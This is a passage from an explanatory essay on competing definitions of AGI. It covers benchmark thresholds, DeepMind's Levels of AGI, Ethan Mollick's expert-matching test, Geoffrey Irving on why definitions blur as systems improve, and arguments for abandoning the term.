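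If the threshold is below 100%, a model can pass without fully meeting a requirement that carries little weight. Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could reach 95% with only half the points for on-the-spot reasoning. People who consider novelty essential would probably want a minimum score for that ability as well as a high total.

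Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* replaces the single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance. An emerging system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert system the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a virtuoso system the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. The framework rates narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaFold can be superhuman at predicting protein shapes without being an AGI. When DeepMind published the framework in 2023, the company classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI and said no system had yet reached competent AGI.

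In this framework, learning new skills is one of the abilities a general system needs, but not the main condition. DeepMind also judges capabilities rather than processes, which removes the clause about reasoning and recombination. With several levels, the boundary between any two matters less, and people can argue about which level Astra has reached instead of whether it is an AGI. But DeepMind did not provide a complete list of tasks, so two people could still assign the same system to different levels.

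Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, leaves novelty out of his definition. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he counts an AI as an AGI if it matches "most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. He excludes work that involves the physical world or other people. By this definition, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, a later model than Astra, to be "almost" AGI. Both uses of "most" are still imprecise, because matching 51% of experts at 51% of tasks is much easier than matching 90% of them at 90% of tasks.

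Mollick nevertheless chose some unfamiliar tasks to test the model. He asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a project for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. If Fable had followed a published guide, the result would have been just as useful to Mollick, but he would have learned less about what else Fable could do. Testers can therefore choose tasks for their novelty even when novelty is not part of the definition. This answers much of Chollet's complaint about skill gained from large amounts of data, without anyone having to prove that a system never recombines what it has learned.

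### Why AGI seems vaguer at close range

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued that definitions of AGI were bound to seem vaguer as systems came closer to meeting them. For example, suppose five definitions set pass marks of 30, 50, 60, 80 and 95 on the same scale. If the best system scores 10, it fails all five, and people can talk about AGI without saying which definition they mean. If a later system scores 65, it meets three definitions and fails two, so the differences between them start to matter even though the definitions haven't changed.

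On this view, the confusion over Astra doesn't necessarily mean that critics are moving the standard or companies are evading it. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognize, but that it hadn't happened that way. If the five pass marks are a good model, agreement should return when a system exceeds all five.

But real definitions do not share a scale. A system could keep improving at mathematics and office work while remaining poor at storing memories or unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so the definitions might disagree for many years. Disagreement suggests that AI has met some of the easier definitions, but it is weak evidence of how far AI is from meeting the hardest.

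### Whether to abandon the term

Some people would rather stop using the term AGI. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested it was "sort of" here. Siegler agrees that it has become a marketing term. The strongest reason to abandon it is that more specific claims are easier to check. Diario TI recommends stating which tasks a system can do, how reliably, under what conditions and with how much human help. Someone who knew all this would learn little more from being told whether the system was an AGI.

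Economists can also study the effects of AI without settling what AGI is. Roytburg describes a proposal by Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, to use real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each additional percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending by large technology companies. Astra's release had little effect on them. Real rates reflect what investors expect rather than what a system can do, so they could not replace a test of ability.

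People would still have reasons to make broad claims if they abandoned the term "AGI". Walsh agrees that it is a marketing term, but thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Altman says that people at OpenAI now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Johnson's questions about which humans a system is smarter than, and at what, apply equally to "superintelligence".
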